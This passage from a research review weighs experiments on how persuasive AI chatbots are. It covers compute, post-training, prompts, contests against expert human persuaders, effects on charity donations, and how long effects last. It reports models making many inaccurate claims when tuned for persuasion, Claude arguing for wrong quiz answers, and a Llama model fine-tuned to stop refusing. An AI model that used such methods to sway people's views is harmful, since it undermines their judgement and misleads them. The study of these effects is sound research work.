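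Imitation had almost no effect, but the reward model added 2.3 points to the open-weight models. It raised the smallest one, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. The table compares these gains with the others in *Levers*.

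| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not clearly above zero) |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
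| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Changing a model's instructions took fewer resources than the other changes. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out and listening to the person's views. The number of checkable claims a model made strongly predicted how persuasive it was.

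No method of personalisation added more than 1 point, even when the model or its reward model had a person's age, politics, education and reasons for their view. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an earlier experiment with GPT-4, found no statistically clear difference between political messages written for a particular reader and messages written for anyone. These results reduce the worry that a system could persuade people by learning their weak points, though an AI companion that someone has used for a year would have far more information about them than a questionnaire provides.

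A smaller experiment reached almost the opposite result about training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with weakened safeguards. They trained it first on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions by the model at one of these stages, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 SD compared with the conspiracy stage alone. Training on the pairs added only 0.03 SD, which was too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

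The difference from *Levers* is probably due partly to the starting models. Those in *Levers* already held ordinary conversations and had instructions to persuade, so they had less to learn from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned from conspiracy websites, with a prompt asking for its opinion. The next stage used a prompt asking for more persuasive text, so some of the gain may come from teaching the model what its task was. In the same experiment GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, although much larger studies found it clearly persuasive. The experiment averaged fewer than 170 people per group, which may have been too few to detect ordinary effects.

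### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check the 466,769 factual claims in the *Levers* conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to supply facts, and 78% of the time with other instructions. Overall, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. The reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

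Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same, so scale alone does not explain the decline in accuracy. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier.

False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model that tries to supply 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, forbidding false claims removed most of the model's ability to promote a theory. A false conspiracy theory has few true arguments in its favour, whereas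 policy questions usually have true arguments on both sides.

It matters little for people's judgement whether the false claims cause the persuasion or only accompany it. Many people would object on learning that a third of what changed their mind was wrong. If future gains in persuasion come from the same methods, each extra point will be more likely to compromise judgement than a point gained with accurate claims. Developers could avoid this by training models for accuracy and persuasion together. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations raised its accuracy by almost 5 percentage points without making it less persuasive.

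### Comparisons of newer models

The newest models in *Levers* date from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later ones in two experiments. In the first, run in August 2025 with 12,988 American participants, four models argued either that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side. The last two columns combine both issues and compare plain instructions to persuade with the information prompt from *Levers*.

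| Model | Tuition fees | Minimum wage | Plain instructions | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

These numbers look larger than those in *Levers* because they count people who crossed a threshold, while *Levers* averaged movement along a scale. Each figure has a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect by more than 4 percentage points. An instruction that makes one generation of models more persuasive may therefore have the opposite effect on another, and a rule about what makes AI persuasive may not hold for later models.

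The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. Across the two experiments, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the second experiment does not cleanly show how much more persuasive the newer models are. Its chatbots always argued against the participant's own view, while those in the first argued one fixed side, and people who disagree with a chatbot have further to move. Only Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it is the only direct link between them. The chatbots also wrote more in the second experiment, with a median of 757 words per conversation compared with 614.

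Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They note that all four models in the first experiment beat a human campaign advertisement, whereas an earlier study with Claude 3.5 found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. These results are consistent with models becoming more persuasive over time, but we can't tell from an indirect comparison of two studies how much of the change comes from the models.

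*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much later GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.20. The models used the same information-based strategy on political questions, and Opus 4.6 was consistently the best. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks both Claude models first, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the ranking is consistent with the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Clark's ranking places Opus 4.1 above the newer GPT-5.4, so a model's developer can matter more than its release date. Not every experiment used all six models, so small differences between them are uncertain.

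Across the first two of these experiments, the average AI effect was 13.9 points. The two-point difference from GPT-4o's 11.8 points in *Levers* is not a reliable measure of progress, because the later experiments covered only ten issues, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes instead of nine, and the models always had the information prompt.

The strongest evidence that newer generations of models are more persuasive comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 4 to 11 points more than standard GPT-4o. This gain is larger than the results on compute would suggest. But the newer models talked with a different group of participants, and some of the gain may come from their longer replies, which can't keep getting longer without losing readers.

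### A yearly projection

The *Levers* results allow a rough forecast of what scale alone would add. Suppose that developers multiply the compute they use by five each year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so a fivefold increase brings 0.7 of the gain from a tenfold increase:

1.59 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 points a year

If compute grows fivefold a year, the plausible range for the gain per tenfold increase implies a yearly gain of 0.7 to 1.5 points. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would be about 0.5 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. With fivefold growth and the weaker trend among commercial models, the gain would be about 0.2 points a year, though the data are also consistent with a small yearly decline.

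At 1.1 points a year, the effect would grow by about 5.6 points in five years and 11 points in ten. Starting from GPT-4o's 11.8 points in March 2025, it would reach about 23 points in 2035. That would be a very large effect for one short conversation, and enough to change the result of many votes if many people had such conversations, but models would still be far from able to persuade anyone of anything. If scale were the only source of improvement, the evidence from single conversations would suggest that the period of uncompromised judgement is ending slowly, and a commitment within the next few years would be hard to justify on this ground.

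Ten years of fivefold annual growth would also mean almost ten million times as much compute, far beyond any model in the data. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that investment can sustain such growth indefinitely and note that there may be firm psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Both are reasons to expect persuasiveness to rise less than projected.

The main reason to expect faster growth than projected is post-training, which the projection leaves out. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points between two versions less than eight months apart, as much as scale is projected to add in three years. Such gains need no new data centre, and published figures on compute can't be used to predict them. Developers can also combine improvements. When the researchers selected the *Levers* conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation, the effect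 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points for the average condition. That difference equals about six years of projected growth, and anyone could have achieved it in the spring of 2025 by combining existing methods.

Projecting a gain of 3.5 points every eight months would be just as wrong. Two versions of one model are too few to establish a trend, and the jump may have come from a change that OpenAI could make only once, such as encouraging the model to supply more facts. Post-training can also make models less persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, and OpenAI could presumably extend that behaviour to other subjects. But this protects people only from models whose developers choose to train them that way. Once a small open-weight model with a reward model can match a leading commercial model from a few months earlier, anyone with modest resources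 can build a capable persuader without the developer's consent.

### The top of the scale

A scale that ends at 100 makes progress look slower as effects grow. Suppose half of a group rate their agreement at 30 and the other half at 90, and a persuader can move anyone by 20 points if there is room. The first half move to 50, but the second half can move only to 100, so the average effect is 15 points. A persuader twice as strong moves the first half by 40 points and the second half by only 10, for an average of 25. Doubling the persuader's strength therefore increases the measured effect by only two-thirds. The average effect in this group can't exceed 40 points, however strong the persuader becomes.

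Researchers limit this problem by choosing issues on which average opinion starts near the middle of the scale, as both the single-message study and *Levers* did. The end of the scale is therefore unlikely to explain why single messages seemed to approach a limit of about 12 points. It would matter more for shifts of 25 or 30 points, because many people who began in mild agreement would reach the end of the scale.

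One remedy is to look separately at people who initially disagreed, since they have the most room to move. In *Levers*, the most persuasive combinations shifted these people by 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 points for all participants. If the overall effect stopped growing but each new generation of models still moved opponents further, the plateau would reflect the limits of the measurement scale rather than a limit on how persuasive models can be.

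## Contests between AI and human persuaders

People have always lived among skilled persuaders, and the argument for fixing values early depends on people's judgement having mostly survived this. An AI only as persuasive as a good canvasser would add to a pressure people already cope with, although it could apply that pressure much more often. An AI that reliably beat the best human persuaders would be new, and how worrying that would be depends on how large its lead is and where the lead comes from.

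### Early contests

IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system for formal debates. Nature Asia reported in 2021 that the system had debated human experts in public and lost. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim of IBM says that across 80 topics it was "somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters. A human audience scored the debates, so this result reflects how well the system seemed to debate, which may differ from how much it changed listeners' opinions.

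*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant between December 2023 and April 2024. Each pair received one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

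People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without that data. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human end above a certain level of agreement. Their odds are 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. Raising these odds by 81.2% gives about 1.21, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%, an increase of about 15 percentage points.

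The study's other well-known figure, 64.4%, expresses the same result differently. Take one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and leave out the pairs in which both were equally persuaded. In 64.4% of the remaining pairs, the person who debated GPT-4 was the more persuaded of the two:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

GPT-4 won 64.4% of these comparisons, while two equally good debaters would each win 50%. This percentage is not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed. In a simpler analysis, its average lead was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9% of the scale's range.

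Without personal data, GPT-4 had no clear lead over human opponents. The odds were 21.9% higher, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. The original article concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data is not statistically significant, so the experiment no longer conflicts with the very small gains from personalisation reported in *Levers*.

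The format probably affected the results too. Participants had to defend a side, and in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, they tended to move towards the side they had defended. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from stopping people from convincing themselves. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the human debaters. Later experiments suggest that this made it much less persuasive.

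### Persuaders with money at stake

The human debaters in that experiment earned the same whether or not they convinced anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for success. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. For each question, the persuader had to promote an answer that was randomly either right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

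Participants chose the answer that Claude promoted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Participants working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Their accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude promoted the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it promoted a wrong one. Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. Claude's lead was larger when promoting wrong answers, but this doesn't show that it was especially good at deception, since accuracy had more room to fall from 70% than to rise.

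A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It was no better than humans at promoting right answers, but it was somewhat better at promoting wrong ones. People chose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time when DeepSeek promoted it, compared with 28.2% when a human did. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders lost almost no influence in the same situation. This suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI within minutes, although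 the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who see through one deception may be harder to persuade in general.

This is a modest point against the claim that compromised judgement cannot repair itself. However, people could catch Claude misleading them because they sometimes knew the answer. On questions of value, they would rarely have such firm knowledge to check its claims against.

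### Why the average result was a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that had compared language models directly with humans by May 2025, the only ones that met its conditions. They included 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. The models and humans were effectively tied. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a plausible range from 0.05 less persuasive to 0.09 more persuasive.

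But an estimated 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (a statistic called *I²*). GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 produced five of the 12 results. Seven results came from static messages, and some studies measured how effective a message seemed rather than whether it changed anyone's mind. The average therefore mixes early models writing short texts about vaccines with later ones holding conversations about politics.

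Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences. When they considered the model, format and subject together, the models did better against humans in conversations than in static messages, by about 0.49 SD. But the same analysis made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers estimated too many influences from too few results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. The safest conclusion is that in early 2025 there was no general answer to whether AI or humans persuaded better. An average tie across old models and short texts is weak evidence about conversations with current models.

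### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Ordinary participants are a weak standard, even when they have money at stake. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against much better opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper, revised in November 2026, is a later version of the six-model study in which Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best. Its four experiments include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

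In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI or a human persuader, or joined a control group. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation on policy had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far AI's average effect exceeded that of each group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
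|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| World championship debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and they competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. The debaters each held about five practice conversations. The canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm, had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but AI was almost twice as persuasive.

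Individual humans differed surprisingly little in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that persuaders within the same group typically varied by only about 0.7 points, and no individual human exceeded the AI average. World championship debaters were only 3.6 points ahead of randomly chosen laypeople. In typed conversation with a stranger, even a very skilled person seems unable to do much better than an unskilled one.

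For the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Debaters without coaching had trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with AI conversations from their own experiment, so coaching may have closed about a third of the gap. But the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to coaching, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

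### Donations to charity

People can change a rating on a scale without giving up any money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They gave participants a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve, competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

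Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers knew the cause well, but they usually work by voice and often face to face, which they could not do here.

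The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond what people say in surveys. However, participants had received the money only minutes earlier, and giving a few pence to a famous charity goes against few people's values. Many who already approved of the charity may only have needed a reason to act. It would be much more worrying if AI had persuaded people to pay for something they initially opposed.

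Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to helping people plan their donation. They found it more empathetic than the canvassers, too. But they may have rated it higher on all these measures mostly because it had convinced them, so the ratings do little to explain how it won.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

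A better explanation comes from the second policy experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to human speed and message length. These models took about a minute and a half to reply and wrote 55 words at a time, much like the debaters. Models without the limits replied in less than a second and wrote 294 words at a time. The limits reduced AI's effect by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters.

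So AI's lead over experts came from writing more and faster, and at an equal pace it was no better than a well-coached debater. Matching one is still remarkable for a system that anyone can use, but it is different from discovering arguments, or weaknesses in human psychology, that no debater knows about.

The researchers think the key factor is *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The limits cut this number from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with humans, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (*R²* = 0.89). This result describes group averages and does not mean that counting claims would predict any one person's change of mind. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

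The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with roughly the same gain. The test gives a rough idea of its size. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 explains the whole loss of 4.2 points, then one doubling is worth

4.2 × ln(2) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

A persuader would gain about as much by going from 37 claims to 74 as by going from 12 to 24, but would need three times as many additional claims. Reading speed also limits how much a persuader can say. Six replies of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words in 14 minutes. Three times as much would be about 380 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. If AI's lead depends on volume, adding claims can't increase it much further unless conversations become longer or claims shorter.

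The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, because the test changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and nobody varied the claims alone. Participants' ratings are consistent with the explanation. The limits lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood. They also found the slower AI more human. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding alone probably would not make the AI more persuasive.

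AI may also win because it sounds more certain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders, and that this statistically explained part of its lead. But in the contest with experts, AI used fewer of these words than humans and still won. Length may explain more of the results. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14, although the analysis could not show that length caused Claude's lead. In the earlier debates, GPT-4 was limited to a few sentences and had no clear lead without personal data.

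AI also doesn't seem to win by understanding the people it talks to. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader had to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. The right facts to reveal depended on what the other player already knew and cared about. In the first experiment, that player was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, excelled when it could see the program's knowledge and preferences. When it had to find them out by asking, it did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. When the other player was a person, o3 persuaded better than humans did, though the difference was clear only when it could see what the person knew and cared about. Moore and colleagues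 conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they know and want, for instance through rhetoric.

In 71% of the human conversations in the policy experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and AI led them by 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so another group might have used stories better. Still, the result agrees with *Levers*, in which instructions to supply facts worked better than moral reframing or deep canvassing.

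### What the number of claims does to judgement

A large number of claims might persuade people for several reasons. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, and a long list is more likely to include the one argument that resolves a particular person's doubts. People may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. They would probably not mind learning that an AI had found the argument they needed, but they might well object to learning that the quantity alone had impressed them. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, so their results do not show how much of the effect compromised people's judgement.

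The findings on accuracy are less reassuring. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A reader who receives almost 300 words at once has little chance to check the claims.

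Human persuaders also make false claims. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were much less accurate. Replacing a human campaigner with an accurate model could therefore leave people better informed, even if the model changed their views more. But the participants could not tell whether their model was one of the accurate ones.

### What "superhuman" means here

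In these experiments, AI was superhuman in the ordinary sense that it beat the best humans available at the same task. AI persuasion therefore does not stop at the level people already face from each other, at least in typed conversation. But the argument for early commitment is about AI that could talk people into anything, and being about five points more persuasive than an expert is far from that.

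The average effect of 13.9 points is large for one conversation. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the most persuasive AI systems available. Some of them had been only mildly opposed, so a small change was enough to move them past the midpoint. Most of the average effect had disappeared when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The proposals also concerned policies, so the study did not test whether AI could change more basic values, such as caring about one's children.

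The conditions of the contests also favored AI. Hackenburg and colleagues blocked copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, but this also kept them from pasting in prepared answers, which human campaigners often use. They also could not start typing while they waited for a reply. Speech would change the contest more than lifting these restrictions. The debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute would say almost 240 in that time. An AI would also have to speak slowly enough for people to follow. If AI leads because it writes faster and produces more text, its lead could be much smaller in a spoken conversation, but none of these experiments tested one.

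The persuaders and participants were also strangers to each other. People often change their minds because of someone they know, such as a friend or their doctor, and AI may not have the same lead over those people. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also have done better than the people in these contests. All the participants were paid volunteers, and many took part several times. AI led in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so no single type of participant explains its lead. But the data don't include people who would never agree to a 14-minute political conversation with a stranger.

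Cost may matter more than the five-point lead. A canvasser who earns £140 an hour can talk with perhaps four people in that time, whereas a company can run thousands of AI conversations at once. Even an AI that only equalled a good debater would let any campaign have a persuader that skilled. Hackenburg and colleagues think that this could concentrate influence in organisations that can pay for the best systems. If every side has the same systems, influence may pass instead to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. Low-cost AI persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones.

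The source of AI's lead matters as much as its size for the question of timing. If the lead comes from delivering more claims, further gains should slow down. But the experiment by Moore and colleagues points to a way around that limit. A later model that combined o3's persuasiveness with skill at finding out what its listener knew and cared about might become much more persuasive without writing more.

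## How long the effects last

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave within minutes of a conversation. In five projects, researchers also surveyed participants again weeks or months later. One is the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports in full. The table gives each project's retention, the share of the immediate persuasive effect still present at the later survey. Effects are in points unless otherwise noted, and an asterisk marks a figure calculated from other published figures.

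| Study | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 | No clear change | Close to 100% |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic conspiracy theories | 35–44 days | 13.1 | 6.4* | 49% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers*, GPT-4o only | 1 month | 10* | 4* | 36% and 42% |
| US election experiment, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | 2–3 | 1* | About a third |
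| Hackenburg and colleagues, contests, AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| The same contests, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (not clearly above zero) | 5% |
| The same project, donations after talking with AI | 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | – |
| The same project, donations after talking with canvassers | 4.5 months | 6.6 pence | Not detectable | – |

Effects on political attitudes shrank by more than half within a month, and AI's effect in the contests shrank by about six-sevenths within ten months. The remaining 1.9-point effect was small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, and AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. In the donation follow-up, participants received a new £1 and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with canvassers, but the plausible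 range ran from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more, so a lasting difference of a few pence can't be ruled out.

### Who came back

About seven in ten participants returned for follow-up in the three projects that published both starting and follow-up counts. Costello and colleagues started with 774 people and heard from 631 after ten days and 529 after two months. These counts predate the 2026 correction to their data. Rabb and colleagues heard from 896 of 1,224. In the contests on policy questions, 2,782 of about 4,055 people rated their attitudes again. The main article on *Levers* doesn't include the number who returned.

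Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the contests but not the September 2026 follow-up, so they could have chosen its analysis after seeing the data. They did reuse the preregistered statistical models. Costello and colleagues preregistered their studies and promised to label any unplanned analysis "post hoc", a label they did not give to the follow-up. Rabb and colleagues preregistered their design and main predictions. The experiments in *Levers* and *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* were also preregistered, but that alone does not show that the plans covered the follow-ups.

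Missing participants could distort estimates of how long the effects last if people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to return. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who returned had started with much the same beliefs as those who did not. When the researchers assumed that everyone missing had gone back to their original belief, they still found an effect of 12.7 points. But they put the missing share at 14%, which is closer to the share missing from the ten-day survey than from the two-month one, when almost a third were missing. In the contests, people who had talked with AI and people who had talked with humans were about equally likely to return.

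### Different ways of measuring retention

The percentages in the table do not all measure the same thing. Rabb and colleagues used a method from the election study, checking how well the change in each person's rating right after the conversation predicted the change still visible at the follow-up. The result was 0.49, where 1 would mean that people kept the whole change and 0 that they kept none of it. This method is more precise than comparing the groups again because it takes account of people whose ratings never changed. However, it tracks whether changes lasted regardless of what caused them, so it makes less use of the random assignment.

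A simpler calculation gives a much higher figure. Among people who had discussed their antisemitic theory with the AI, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. By that measure they kept 80% of the change:

(82.3 − 70.3) ÷ (82.3 − 67.4) ≈ 0.8

The gap arises mostly because belief in the control group also fell between the two surveys. Everyone in the experiment had qualified by rating the theory highly, and some had probably rated it higher that day than they usually would. Their ratings fell when they answered again, even though no AI had tried to persuade them. The difference between the groups therefore shrank, although belief in the persuaded group had barely risen again.

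This makes the near-perfect retention in the first conspiracy experiment less certain, because Costello and colleagues based it on belief not changing after the conversation, which is closer to the 80% measure than to the 49% one. There is a comparison with the control group for other conspiracy theories that participants believed but had not discussed. Belief in these had fallen by 6.1 points more than in the control group right after the conversation, and by 5.3 points more two months later. That is still almost 90% retention, though the plausible range for the later figure is 2.3 to 8.4 points.

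The choice of method matters most for the one result that comes close to a change in values. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the conversation raised their rating of Jews by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 53% of this change remained at the follow-up. When they simply compared the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, they found no clear difference. The group was small, so this comparison may have missed a lasting improvement, but the evidence for one is weak.

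### Why one curve does not fit

An effect that loses the same share of its remaining size every month follows an exponential curve. One number then describes the whole decline, the half-life, which is the time the effect takes to halve. Any single follow-up gives an estimate of it:

half-life = delay × ln(2) ÷ ln(1 ÷ retention)

In *Levers*, retention of 36% after one month implies a half-life of 0.68 months, and retention of 42% implies 0.80 months. In the contests, most people answered again after about ten months, so the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 gives

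10 × ln(2) ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

No single half-life can produce both results. If the effect in the contests had halved every 0.8 months, only about 0.002 points would have been left after ten months, and 0.2 points even among people who answered after five months. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of the effect would survive the first month, twice what *Levers* found. The uncertainty in the contests is too small to explain the difference, since the plausible range for the remaining effect corresponds to half-lives between two and five months.

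Perhaps most of an effect fades quickly while a small part stays. Suppose that 14% of it is permanent and the other 86% has a half-life of two and a half weeks. About 40% of the original effect would then remain after one month and 14% after ten months, which matches both studies. The match is weak evidence, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two points, but there are good reasons to expect this shape. People may forget the arguments and keep some of the conclusion. People also differ, and if many soon drift back while a few change their minds for good, the average effect will fall steeply at first and then level off.

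Some of the early loss could be because people initially exaggerated how far they had moved, out of politeness or to please the researchers. Rabb and colleagues tested for this by telling one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving any counterarguments. These people could easily guess what the researchers hoped for, but their belief fell by only about 4 points compared with the control group, against 13 for those who had the full conversation. Politeness is also a poor explanation for the effect that remained in the contests, since people were unlikely to still be trying to please a chat partner from ten months earlier.

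Differences between the studies could also explain the mismatch, even if no part of the effect is permanent. The contests used mostly newer models, always had them argue by supplying facts, and involved longer conversations than *Levers* did. If such conversations have longer-lasting effects, much more than 40% of their effect may have survived the first month. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people several times, for instance after a week, a month and a year. Costello and colleagues surveyed people twice, but found almost no fading to track.

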